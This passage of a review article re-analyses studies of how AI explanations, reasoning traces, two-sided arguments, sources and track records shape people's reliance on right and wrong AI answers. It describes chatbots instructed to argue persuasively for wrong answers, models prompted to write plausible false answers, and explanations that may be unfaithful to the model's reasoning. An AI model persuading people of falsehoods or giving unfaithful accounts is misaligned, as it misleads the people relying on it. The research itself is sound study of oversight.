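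Spitzer and colleagues checked for the same problem in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the brief group's odds of a right answer (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with step-by-step output, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief output, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, nearly all of them apparently easy, so the second check could have missed a real benefit.

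### Overriding a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports the claim about identifying errors. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step output, but between 63.3% and 80.0% with the list. They suggest that the list's five options look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. However, in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

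The step-by-step reasoning shows no such benefit over the brief output. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with either (30.4% against 25.0% to 30.6%). They could recognise GPT-4's mistakes without a detailed explanation.

When radiologists in the step-by-step group overrode a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4, they must have replaced it with another wrong diagnosis more than half the time. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. Cases that GPT-4 had diagnosed correctly contributed 73.9 percentage points of that score, so the group can have solved at most about 30% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, even though it overrode GPT-4 in about 70% of them.

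### Expertise, task and format

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise explains the difference between the two studies. Xu argues that an expert checks an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a novice treats the explanation as part of the evidence. The radiologists' behaviour fits this account, since they rejected most of the wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats. But expertise made little difference within the radiology study, where general radiologists and specialists working on cases from their own field were both most accurate with step-by-step output. The physicians in the skin study did no better with written explanations than without them.

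The differences between the tasks probably mattered as much. Lay people had only two options, so anyone who gave up a right answer to follow the AI was certain to be wrong. They also had to compare phrases such as "irregular border" with a photograph, without knowing how irregular a border has to be to count as irregular. The radiologists could check much of GPT-4's reasoning by rereading the patient's history. In one sample case, a woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours elsewhere in her body. GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye, and nearly all the reasons it gave restated facts from the written description. A reader can verify those facts in seconds, but doing so does not confirm the diagnosis.

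The formats also differed. In the skin study, GPT-4V had to justify a label that another program had chosen. In the radiology study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis and could do so at greater length. That explanation may still be unfaithful to how GPT-4 reached the diagnosis. The sample step-by-step output begins with the diagnosis and then lists findings in its favour, so a reader can't tell whether those findings led GPT-4 to the diagnosis or only justified it afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues caution that research has found such explanations to be unfaithful.

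The comparison conditions also differed. Xu and colleagues compared written explanations with a label alone, whereas the brief radiology output often included some reasons. The 7.2-point lead therefore combines the advantage of a long explanation over a short one or none with the advantage of better diagnoses.

Across the two studies, longer or more fluent explanations made both lay people and radiologists somewhat more willing to accept right answers. They also made lay people more willing to accept wrong answers, but did not have this effect on radiologists. In the 2024 X-ray study, doctors and students with less training than these radiologists did become more willing to accept wrong answers, like the lay people. The radiologists' apparent resistance was measured with only four wrong step-by-step diagnoses and 23 people, so a different set of cases could give a different result.

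### How typical the results are

The radiology study found an overall benefit from explanations, but only a minority of the experiments in the 2026 review did. The review covers research up to May 2025, and only three of its 45 experiments used language models, so its findings apply more to heat maps and similar methods than to written reasoning.

The lay people's pattern has clearer parallels among clinicians. In three experiments, wrong advice was more likely to lower clinicians' performance when the AI explained it. In two others, explanations had the intended effect, and clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a discussion of how people respond to a language model's visible reasoning, argues that almost every kind of explanation has been shown to change how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily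 helping them tell right advice from wrong.

Expertise has a less consistent effect than the skin study suggests. Nine experiments in the review found that AI help improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. In the two experiments the review cites on wrong advice, experts were less likely to follow it. The review attributes the mixed results to experts accepting fewer recommendations, so they avoid more of the AI's errors but miss more of its corrections.

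*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review, covered trust instead of performance and included ten studies published by March 2023. In five, explanations raised clinicians' trust. In three they had no significant effect, and in two they could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians. In one study, clinicians accepted more recommendations when the AI explained them but became no better at spotting the wrong ones. Some admitted to skipping long explanations, so a 189-word explanation might do less good and less harm on a busy ward.

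Specialists can still benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 82.7% with explained predictions and 79.9% with predictions alone (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

Neither review can show how typical the lay results are, because both included only health professionals. Evidence from ordinary practice is also scarce. Only two of the 45 experiments in the 2026 review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' use of an AI over time.

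## Explanations that argue for an answer and explanations that argue both sides

The written explanations in the skin experiment only argued for the label. A language model can just as easily write the case against an answer. Showing readers both sides might help them recognise wrong answers, or only make them doubt every answer.

### Exam problems that participants could rarely solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations of answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. People who can solve a problem don't need an explanation to judge the answer, so the researchers recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to find the answer themselves.

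Each participant judged whether eight AI answers were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the others at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason not to accept every answer.

All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

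- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer with the full text that R1 had written on the way to it.
- **Summary:** the answer with a summary of that text in under 250 words, similar to what commercial chatbots show.
- **Supporting explanation:** the answer with an argument for it by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which saw the problem and the answer but not R1's reasoning.
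- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer with V3's reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, up to 250 words for each.

### False trust and over-reliance

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person judged correct that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Suppose someone checks 20 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts seven right answers and five wrong ones. Their false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. Their over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that they accepted, which is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

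False trust can be misleading without the number of answers accepted. A cautious person who accepts only two of the 20 answers, one right and one wrong, has a false trust of 50%, and so does someone who accepts all 20. But the first person's over-reliance is 10%, while the second's is 100%.

False trust also falls as the AI improves, even if people get no better at judging its answers. With supporting explanations, participants accepted 74% of the AI's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, which gave a false trust of 44%. If they accepted the same shares from an AI that was right 90% of the time, false trust would fall to 8%, but they would still accept 58% of its mistakes.

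| Display | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

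Palod and colleagues claim that reasoning traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their own table shows that false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an answer without an explanation. Only supporting explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did, and the increase was less than four percentage points.

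They also conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but reasoning traces did equally well. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with two-sided explanations, compared with 6.2 with the answer alone. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

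Any of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers report no significance tests, and each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments. The largest gap in over-reliance is 11.1 points, between supporting and two-sided explanations. Treating the judgments as independent gives a 95% interval for this gap from about 3 points in favour of supporting explanations to 25 points in favour of two-sided explanations.

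Results by familiarity with the problem are even less certain. When participants thought they might solve a problem given more time, two-sided explanations had the lowest false trust (35.7%, against 51.0% for the answer alone). When they said they could not solve it, reasoning traces had slightly lower false trust than two-sided explanations (43.9% against 45.9%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI's answer less accurately with two-sided explanations (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). Some people may have abandoned a sound judgment after reading arguments against a right answer, but the 61.5% may come from as few as 13 judgments.

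### Convincing explanations of how the AI reached its answer

Participants said that 83% of the supporting explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But V3 wrote the supporting explanations without seeing R1's reasoning. The traces were R1's own text, though such text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

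Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces rated helpful were right, compared with about 44% of those with traces rated unhelpful. If participants were using the trace as a sign of whether the answer was right, they reacted to it far more strongly than this difference justified. However, they rated the traces after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

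### Arguments for and against a factual claim

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023, published in 2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested two-sided explanations of factual claims. They compare the format to a single round of debate, which others had already studied. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 for each of five displays, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and written them to be hard to check.

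One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program. A third group saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated from the same paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true. A fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

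ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that answer was right and claims where it was wrong, including for the groups that did not see the answer.

| Display | Accuracy where ChatGPT's answer was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
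| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with one explanation (74%) and with passages (73%), and both groups were much more accurate than people who saw only the claim (59%). But when the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than those who had no help. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy on those claims to 56% (p = .009) but lowered it by 14 points on the claims where ChatGPT was right (p = .008).

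Participants' written reasons show how seeing both sides helped them. In 41.8% of cases they chose the side that seemed stronger, and in 26.9% they noticed that both sides supported the same answer. Sometimes the weaker side contained an obvious error. For example, one true claim said that one spacecraft had visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons. The argument against it cited the planet's 14 known moons as a contradiction, even though 14 is more than 13.

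Other errors came with no such clue. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The explanation supporting the claim repeated that he was third, and the explanation opposing it correctly listed him as fifth, but nothing in either one showed which number was right. Two-sided explanations can therefore show readers that a fact is disputed without helping them work out which side is correct.

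The case against an answer can also be so general that it would fit almost any answer. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, V3's reasons for doubt included the possibility that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an arithmetic error, but V3 did not point to a mistake in the solution. Such objections help only if readers can see that they are weaker than objections to a wrong answer.

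### Better judgment or more doubt

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use it to study decisions made with AI. In the present setting, H is the share of right answers that people accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

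threshold = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A lower threshold means they need less persuading to accept an answer. If two-sided explanations improve judgment, sensitivity should rise. If they only create doubt, the threshold should rise and sensitivity should stay the same.

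The values below are calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures of the two experiments. They are rough because they pool different people and questions.

| Experiment and display | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exam problems, answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Exam problems, supporting explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Exam problems, two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |
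| Factual claims, one explanation | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Factual claims, two-sided explanation | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Factual claims, passages | 0.91 | −0.35 |

Replacing a one-sided explanation with a two-sided one mostly made people harder to persuade. In the fact-checking experiment, sensitivity was almost identical for both types of explanation, and the whole difference was in the threshold. Part of that shift probably occurred because people who saw both sides had no single answer from ChatGPT to defer to. In the exam experiment, people who saw both sides were also shown the AI's answer, and the threshold moved less.

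Compared with showing the answer alone, two-sided explanations of the exam answers raised sensitivity and left the threshold unchanged, so people did not simply become more doubtful. But reasoning traces raised sensitivity by about as much, and the experiment collected so few judgments that differences in sensitivity smaller than about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. The evidence that adding a second side improves judgment is weak, and somewhat weaker than the evidence that it reduces deference to a one-sided explanation.

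Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with a different task. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time made people more willing to say yes, and recommendations with explanations had a larger effect. Neither kind of recommendation changed sensitivity significantly. The shift remained when people could explore other interpretations but still saw the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold for saying yes as people without AI, but they were no more accurate.

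Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias and argue that systems should preserve people's own standards of evidence. That is good advice only if those standards were good to begin with. Without AI, people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was about 1.16, where 0 is neutral. The somewhat lower threshold was closer to neutral and did not make their decisions less accurate overall.

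As with the invented moderation tool, whether more doubt helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. On factual claims, two-sided explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points where ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 where ChatGPT was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT was right less than 60% of the time. On the exam problems, they would lead to higher overall accuracy than supporting explanations only if the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. The AI in that experiment was right half the time, which favoured two-sided explanations.

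A more accurate model changes the balance considerably. If the AI were right on 900 of 1,000 claims and people responded as they did to ChatGPT, two-sided explanations would lead to 126 more mistakes on those 900 claims and 21 fewer on the other 100. A fact-checker might still want them if following a wrong answer were more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The second side also takes time to read. In the exam experiment it added up to 250 words, or roughly a minute at ordinary reading speed. Benk and Miller's participants averaged 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

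### Reading the source

To settle a dispute like the one about Joe Torre's rank, people can check the source. In the fact-checking experiment, participants took 2.5 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia passages and 1.0 minute with ChatGPT's explanation, and their average accuracy was nearly the same. Si and colleagues still recommend the passages, because people who read them did better on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong than people who read the explanations.

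Passages help only if they contain the relevant facts. The ten paragraphs included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the others.

People took the most time, 2.7 minutes, when they saw the explanation beside the passages, so they apparently read the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% with the passages alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results give no sign that having the passages fully protected people from a wrong explanation.

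Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared sources and explanations in a task closer to office work. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of these facts were wrong because the researchers had told the model to write plausible but incorrect answers. One group checked the facts against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and another against a language model's explanation.

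| Help given | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .08), but the groups made very different mistakes. The accuracy and acceptance figures imply that people who saw explanations accepted nearly all the right answers and about 60% of the wrong ones. People who saw the full article accepted 26% of the wrong answers, and those who saw the paragraphs accepted 19%. By the formulas above, sensitivity was about the same in all three groups (1.8 to 2.0), so here too the explanations mainly lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer.

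Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. This gave participants good reason to believe the explanations. But the researchers had prompted that AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. An explanation that people take for an independent check may mislead them more than one they recognise as an argument for one side.

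The paragraphs also had a drawback for answers that combined information from several parts of an article. People who saw only three paragraphs accepted fewer of these answers than people who saw the full text, perhaps because they couldn't find support for every detail.

### Whether people use the evidence when they have it

People often don't open the sources an AI cites. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants clicked on source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren's team instead put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents that opened with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

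In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants said they based their decision on the evidence 67.8% of the time and on the AI's explanation 51.8% of the time. In a pilot, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make participants consider the AI's verdict.

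Written explanations reduced this checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Some readers evidently relied on the explanation instead of opening every document.

Yet less checking did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts. People followed 39.5% of wrong verdicts when the AI gave reasons for its verdict, 32.1% when it gave reasons for its uncertainty and 35.5% when it gave no reasons. Warren and colleagues suggest that quoting the evidence in explanations makes mistakes easier to spot, and one participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic this way. The documents were also short enough to read within the five-minute limit, which would be harder with ten paragraphs or a full scientific article.

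The explanations of uncertainty resembled two-sided explanations because they pointed out which parts of the documents supported the verdict and which conflicted with it. People who saw them followed fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only reasons for the verdict, but also fewer right ones (71.4% against 76.1%). These differences were not significant, though they fit the pattern of a higher threshold for following verdicts. Some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing. Participants could also choose more research, a milder response than calling the verdict wrong, so those who did not follow a right verdict had not necessarily misjudged the claim.

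People who trusted the AI less were also more likely to say they had used the evidence (r = −.29). They may have checked the evidence because they distrusted the AI, or they may have lost trust because checking exposed mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Checking the steps when there is no source

An arithmetic problem has no source document, so a reader can only check the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested which layout of the reasoning makes errors easiest to find. They planted single errors in solutions written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a layout that gave a plan before the working, they located the error 57.1%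 of the time and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Slightly more people preferred the planned layout overall (26%) than the step-by-step one (22%).

These percentages are less precise than they look because the counts behind them seem to be small. The percentages are consistent with participants finding 21 of 22 planted errors in the plain layout, and raising two false alarms in one layout and five in the other. Each participant also saw six versions of the same problem and could have found an error by comparing them, which an ordinary user with only one version can't do.

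The solutions averaged about four steps, and an adult can usually check a step of school arithmetic. The radiologists who read step-by-step diagnoses could also compare many of the stated facts with the patient's history. But participants in the exam experiment were given pages of calculus that few of them could check, and they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

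## How trust changes when the model keeps making errors

A reviewer who uses the same classifier every day can also judge it by its record, and might learn that it is often wrong even if they can't check a particular explanation. But to do that they have to find out which labels were wrong, and many reviewers seldom do. For example, a moderator who removes a post may never hear whether it should have stayed up.

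### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an adviser's record matters with and without such feedback. The advisers were mostly chatbots, not classifiers. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

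The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
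|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: answer without reasons | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: answer without reasons | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

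In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked to GPT-4.5 and saw the right answer after each conversation. They only partly adjusted to its record. Even after it had been wrong four times out of four, it persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. They had felt unsure about that question, so some would have switched anyway, but Jones and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced only about 40%.

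The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other undergraduates, who never saw the right answers. The adviser's record then had no detectable effect on how often participants followed the advice. They did notice some difference between the advisers, rating the always-right one as less frequently incorrect than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to see the right answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who did not see the right answers, the apparent advantage of the always-wrong adviser (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance.

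Feedback could also make people more likely to give up a correct answer they had been confident in. Among participants who had learned that the adviser was right four times out of four, 67% did so, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. The 95% interval for this difference is roughly 10 to 48 percentage points. People who know that a model has a good record may be less prepared for its next mistake.

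The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. All 263 decision-makers, recruited online, saw the right answers. A perfect record made the chatbot much more persuasive than a mixed one, but it made no significant difference for human advisers. On the first question, before advisers had any record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost through errors, not built through successes. However, their exploratory analysis suggests that successes may also build trust. When they compared only questions on which the chatbot was equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfect record raised its rate of persuasion from 74% to 90% (p = .041).

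### What carries over to a classifier

The answers without reasons in the third experiment are the closest match to a classifier's label, because participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. They followed a source with a good record more often than one with a bad record only when they received feedback. The need for feedback therefore doesn't seem to depend on conversation.

These persuasion rates probably don't apply to classifiers. A chatbot can answer objections, which a heat map or a fixed paragraph can't. Conversations persuaded 42% of participants on the fifth question, compared with 17% for answers without reasons. The researchers also instructed the chatbots to defend wrong answers, whereas a classifier's mistakes are usually unintended. No organisation would knowingly deploy a classifier that is always wrong. A drop from 95% to 85% accuracy is more realistic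 and would be much harder to notice in five cases.

In one respect, the experiments made learning without feedback harder than usual. Participants had answered the first four questions confidently, getting two right and two wrong. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two incorrect ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Each adviser therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge an adviser's accuracy by counting disagreements.

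That count is often useful. If a reviewer working alone is right with probability *p*, a classifier is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes on two-option questions are unrelated, then

chance of agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate classifier on 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 56%, while a reviewer who is right half the time would agree with either on 50%. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) suggest that people use agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy, because their participants were sensitive to similar qualities in an adviser with and without feedback.

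### Early errors and first impressions

If people judge a model by the errors they can see, experts and novices should react differently to the same track record. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with pictures of insects and related animals, and analysed answers from 111 people. The experts had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the novices were students, mostly of computing.

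All participants saw the same 40 pictures, with 19 correct and 21 incorrect labels from a simulated classifier. Half saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the incorrect ones first. They rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Apparently, they weren't told which labels were correct.

Experts who saw the correct labels first started with high trust, which fell as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly when the labels became correct. Of these 27 experts, eight later described a small increase in trust, 11 said they distrusted the system throughout, and five said their trust fell even though the labels improved. One noticed the improvement but said that by then they distrusted the system's answers.

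Good performance therefore did little to repair the experts' trust. Their continued distrust may have been justified, because the classifier was wrong on more than half the pictures overall. Order affected the trust ratings during the task, but its lasting effect is less certain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance on a longer trust questionnaire at the end (p = .055).

The order of the errors made no detectable difference to novices. They trusted the system more than experts did and overestimated its accuracy in both conditions. The heat maps gave novices little help because an entomologist had made them by marking the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it, so the marked regions looked sensible even when the label was wrong. Novices could recognise few of the 21 wrong labels they saw as errors.

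A late error can damage trust more than an early one. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people imagine screening pictures for the military or for a social media site. The classifier made at most one error in 14 pictures, always a false alarm. Trust was lowest when a serious error came last, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. Some participants in the social media condition forgave an error on the first picture once the classifier got the rest right.

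The number of errors may explain the difference, because one early mistake followed by 13 correct labels looks like an exception, while 21 mistakes in a row look like incompetence. Freel and colleagues also asked about trust only at the end, so people who saw the error last answered without seeing any correct labels after it. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions.

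### Explanations shown only when trust is low

Distrust can lead reviewers to reject correct labels, and an explanation might persuade them to reconsider. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

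When doctors saw no explanations and initially disagreed with the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

The researchers then showed some participants a short argument for the AI's answer, but only when their trust had fallen below 5. At those moments, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than among participants who never saw explanations, and decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate. The combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance fell by 9% to 38%, so any increase in over-reliance was smaller than the reduction in under-reliance.

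Participants who saw an argument for every answer benefited less, and doctors' decisions became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones, which weakens their trust in all of them. When trust rose above 8, showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, so the reasons may have helped partly by slowing people down.

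The results were similar with a real language model, Llama 3.1. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with the added explanations and 65.1% without them. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without them. Each group had only 30 people.

This approach would be harder to use in ordinary work. The AI needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it, and the researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from earlier interactions. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem. If a reviewer without that feedback loses trust because the classifier has become worse, reading an argument for its next label could lead them to drop a justified suspicion.

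### The errors a reviewer can recognise

When reviewers never learn the outcome, only labels that look wrong to them can lower their trust. A classifier can therefore become much worse without giving novices much reason to notice. As an invented example, suppose its error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, and reviewers mistakenly object to 5% of right labels. Among 1,000 cases, a novice who recognises a tenth of the wrong labels would object to 60 labels before the change and 70 after it. An expert who recognises four fifths of them would object to 200 before and 350 after.

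Reviewers can also mistake their own errors for the model's. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 people predicted whether speed-dating participants wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones that most people feel sure about, though they are not always right. Three simulated models were each right on 70% of these cases but matched the majority's view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them.

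On ten harder cases, where all three models gave identical predictions, people thought the model that had always agreed with the majority was more accurate than the one that had agreed least, and they relied on it more. Yet the model that had agreed least had been right in half of its 12 disagreements with the majority. Without feedback, people can lose trust in a model because it was right when they were wrong, while still trusting one that makes the same mistakes they do.

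An explanation gives reviewers something to check besides the label. Non-experts in the bird experiment could name fewer than one bird in ten, but they could see when three example pictures showed different species. For reviewers like these, a visibly wrong explanation may be the only sign that a label is wrong.

Such a warning could be informative, judging by the chatbot conversations. Jones and colleagues used a language model to tag the transcripts, and it found false statements in 94% of the conversations where a chatbot defended a wrong answer and 7% of those where it defended a right one. If right and wrong answers were equally common, about 93% of the answers defended with a false statement would be wrong.

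But readers have to recognise the statement as false, and the people who most needed that warning, those least sure of their original answer, were the least able to see it. Chatbots were only about one percentage point more persuasive when they argued for the truth among people who had been 50% confident, compared with about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident. In the second experiment, participants resisted some of the false arguments on the first four questions but followed the same adviser on the fifth as readily as if it had always been right.

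Visibly wrong explanations can also lower trust when the model has not become less accurate. Random highlights did this for a tweet classifier whose labels were as accurate as before. Even when bad explanations are more common with wrong labels, a reviewer may need many cases to detect a rise in the error rate. In the invented X-ray example, bad explanations accompany 20% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones, so doubling the error rate from 20% to 40% would raise the share of bad explanations from 28% to 36%. A reviewer would need to count bad explanations in roughly 500 cases before the change and 500 after it to have a good chance of telling the increase from luck.

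An organisation can give reviewers better evidence of a model's accuracy by checking a sample of its labels and telling them how many were correct. When Lu and Yin told 466 people that a model had been right on 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases, that figure mostly determined how much they relied on the model afterwards. How often the model had agreed with them no longer affected their reliance.

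## When reviewers override or correct an imperfect model

Reviewers who doubt a model can reject its label, correct the reason it gave, or report a fault to whoever runs it, depending on the problem. The invented moderation tool correctly labeled one insulting post "offensive" but highlighted "library" and "Friday" as the reason. The reviewer should keep the label and report the highlights. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the reviewer can't remove the insult without leaving the faulty explanation unreported.

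### Code review with detailed explanations

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience whether an open-source project should accept each of nine proposed code changes. GPT-4o had recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants saw three changes with the recommendation alone and three with review comments, which averaged 320 words. The other three came with the comments and further explanations, averaging 473 words, which participants could open by pointing at the relevant code.

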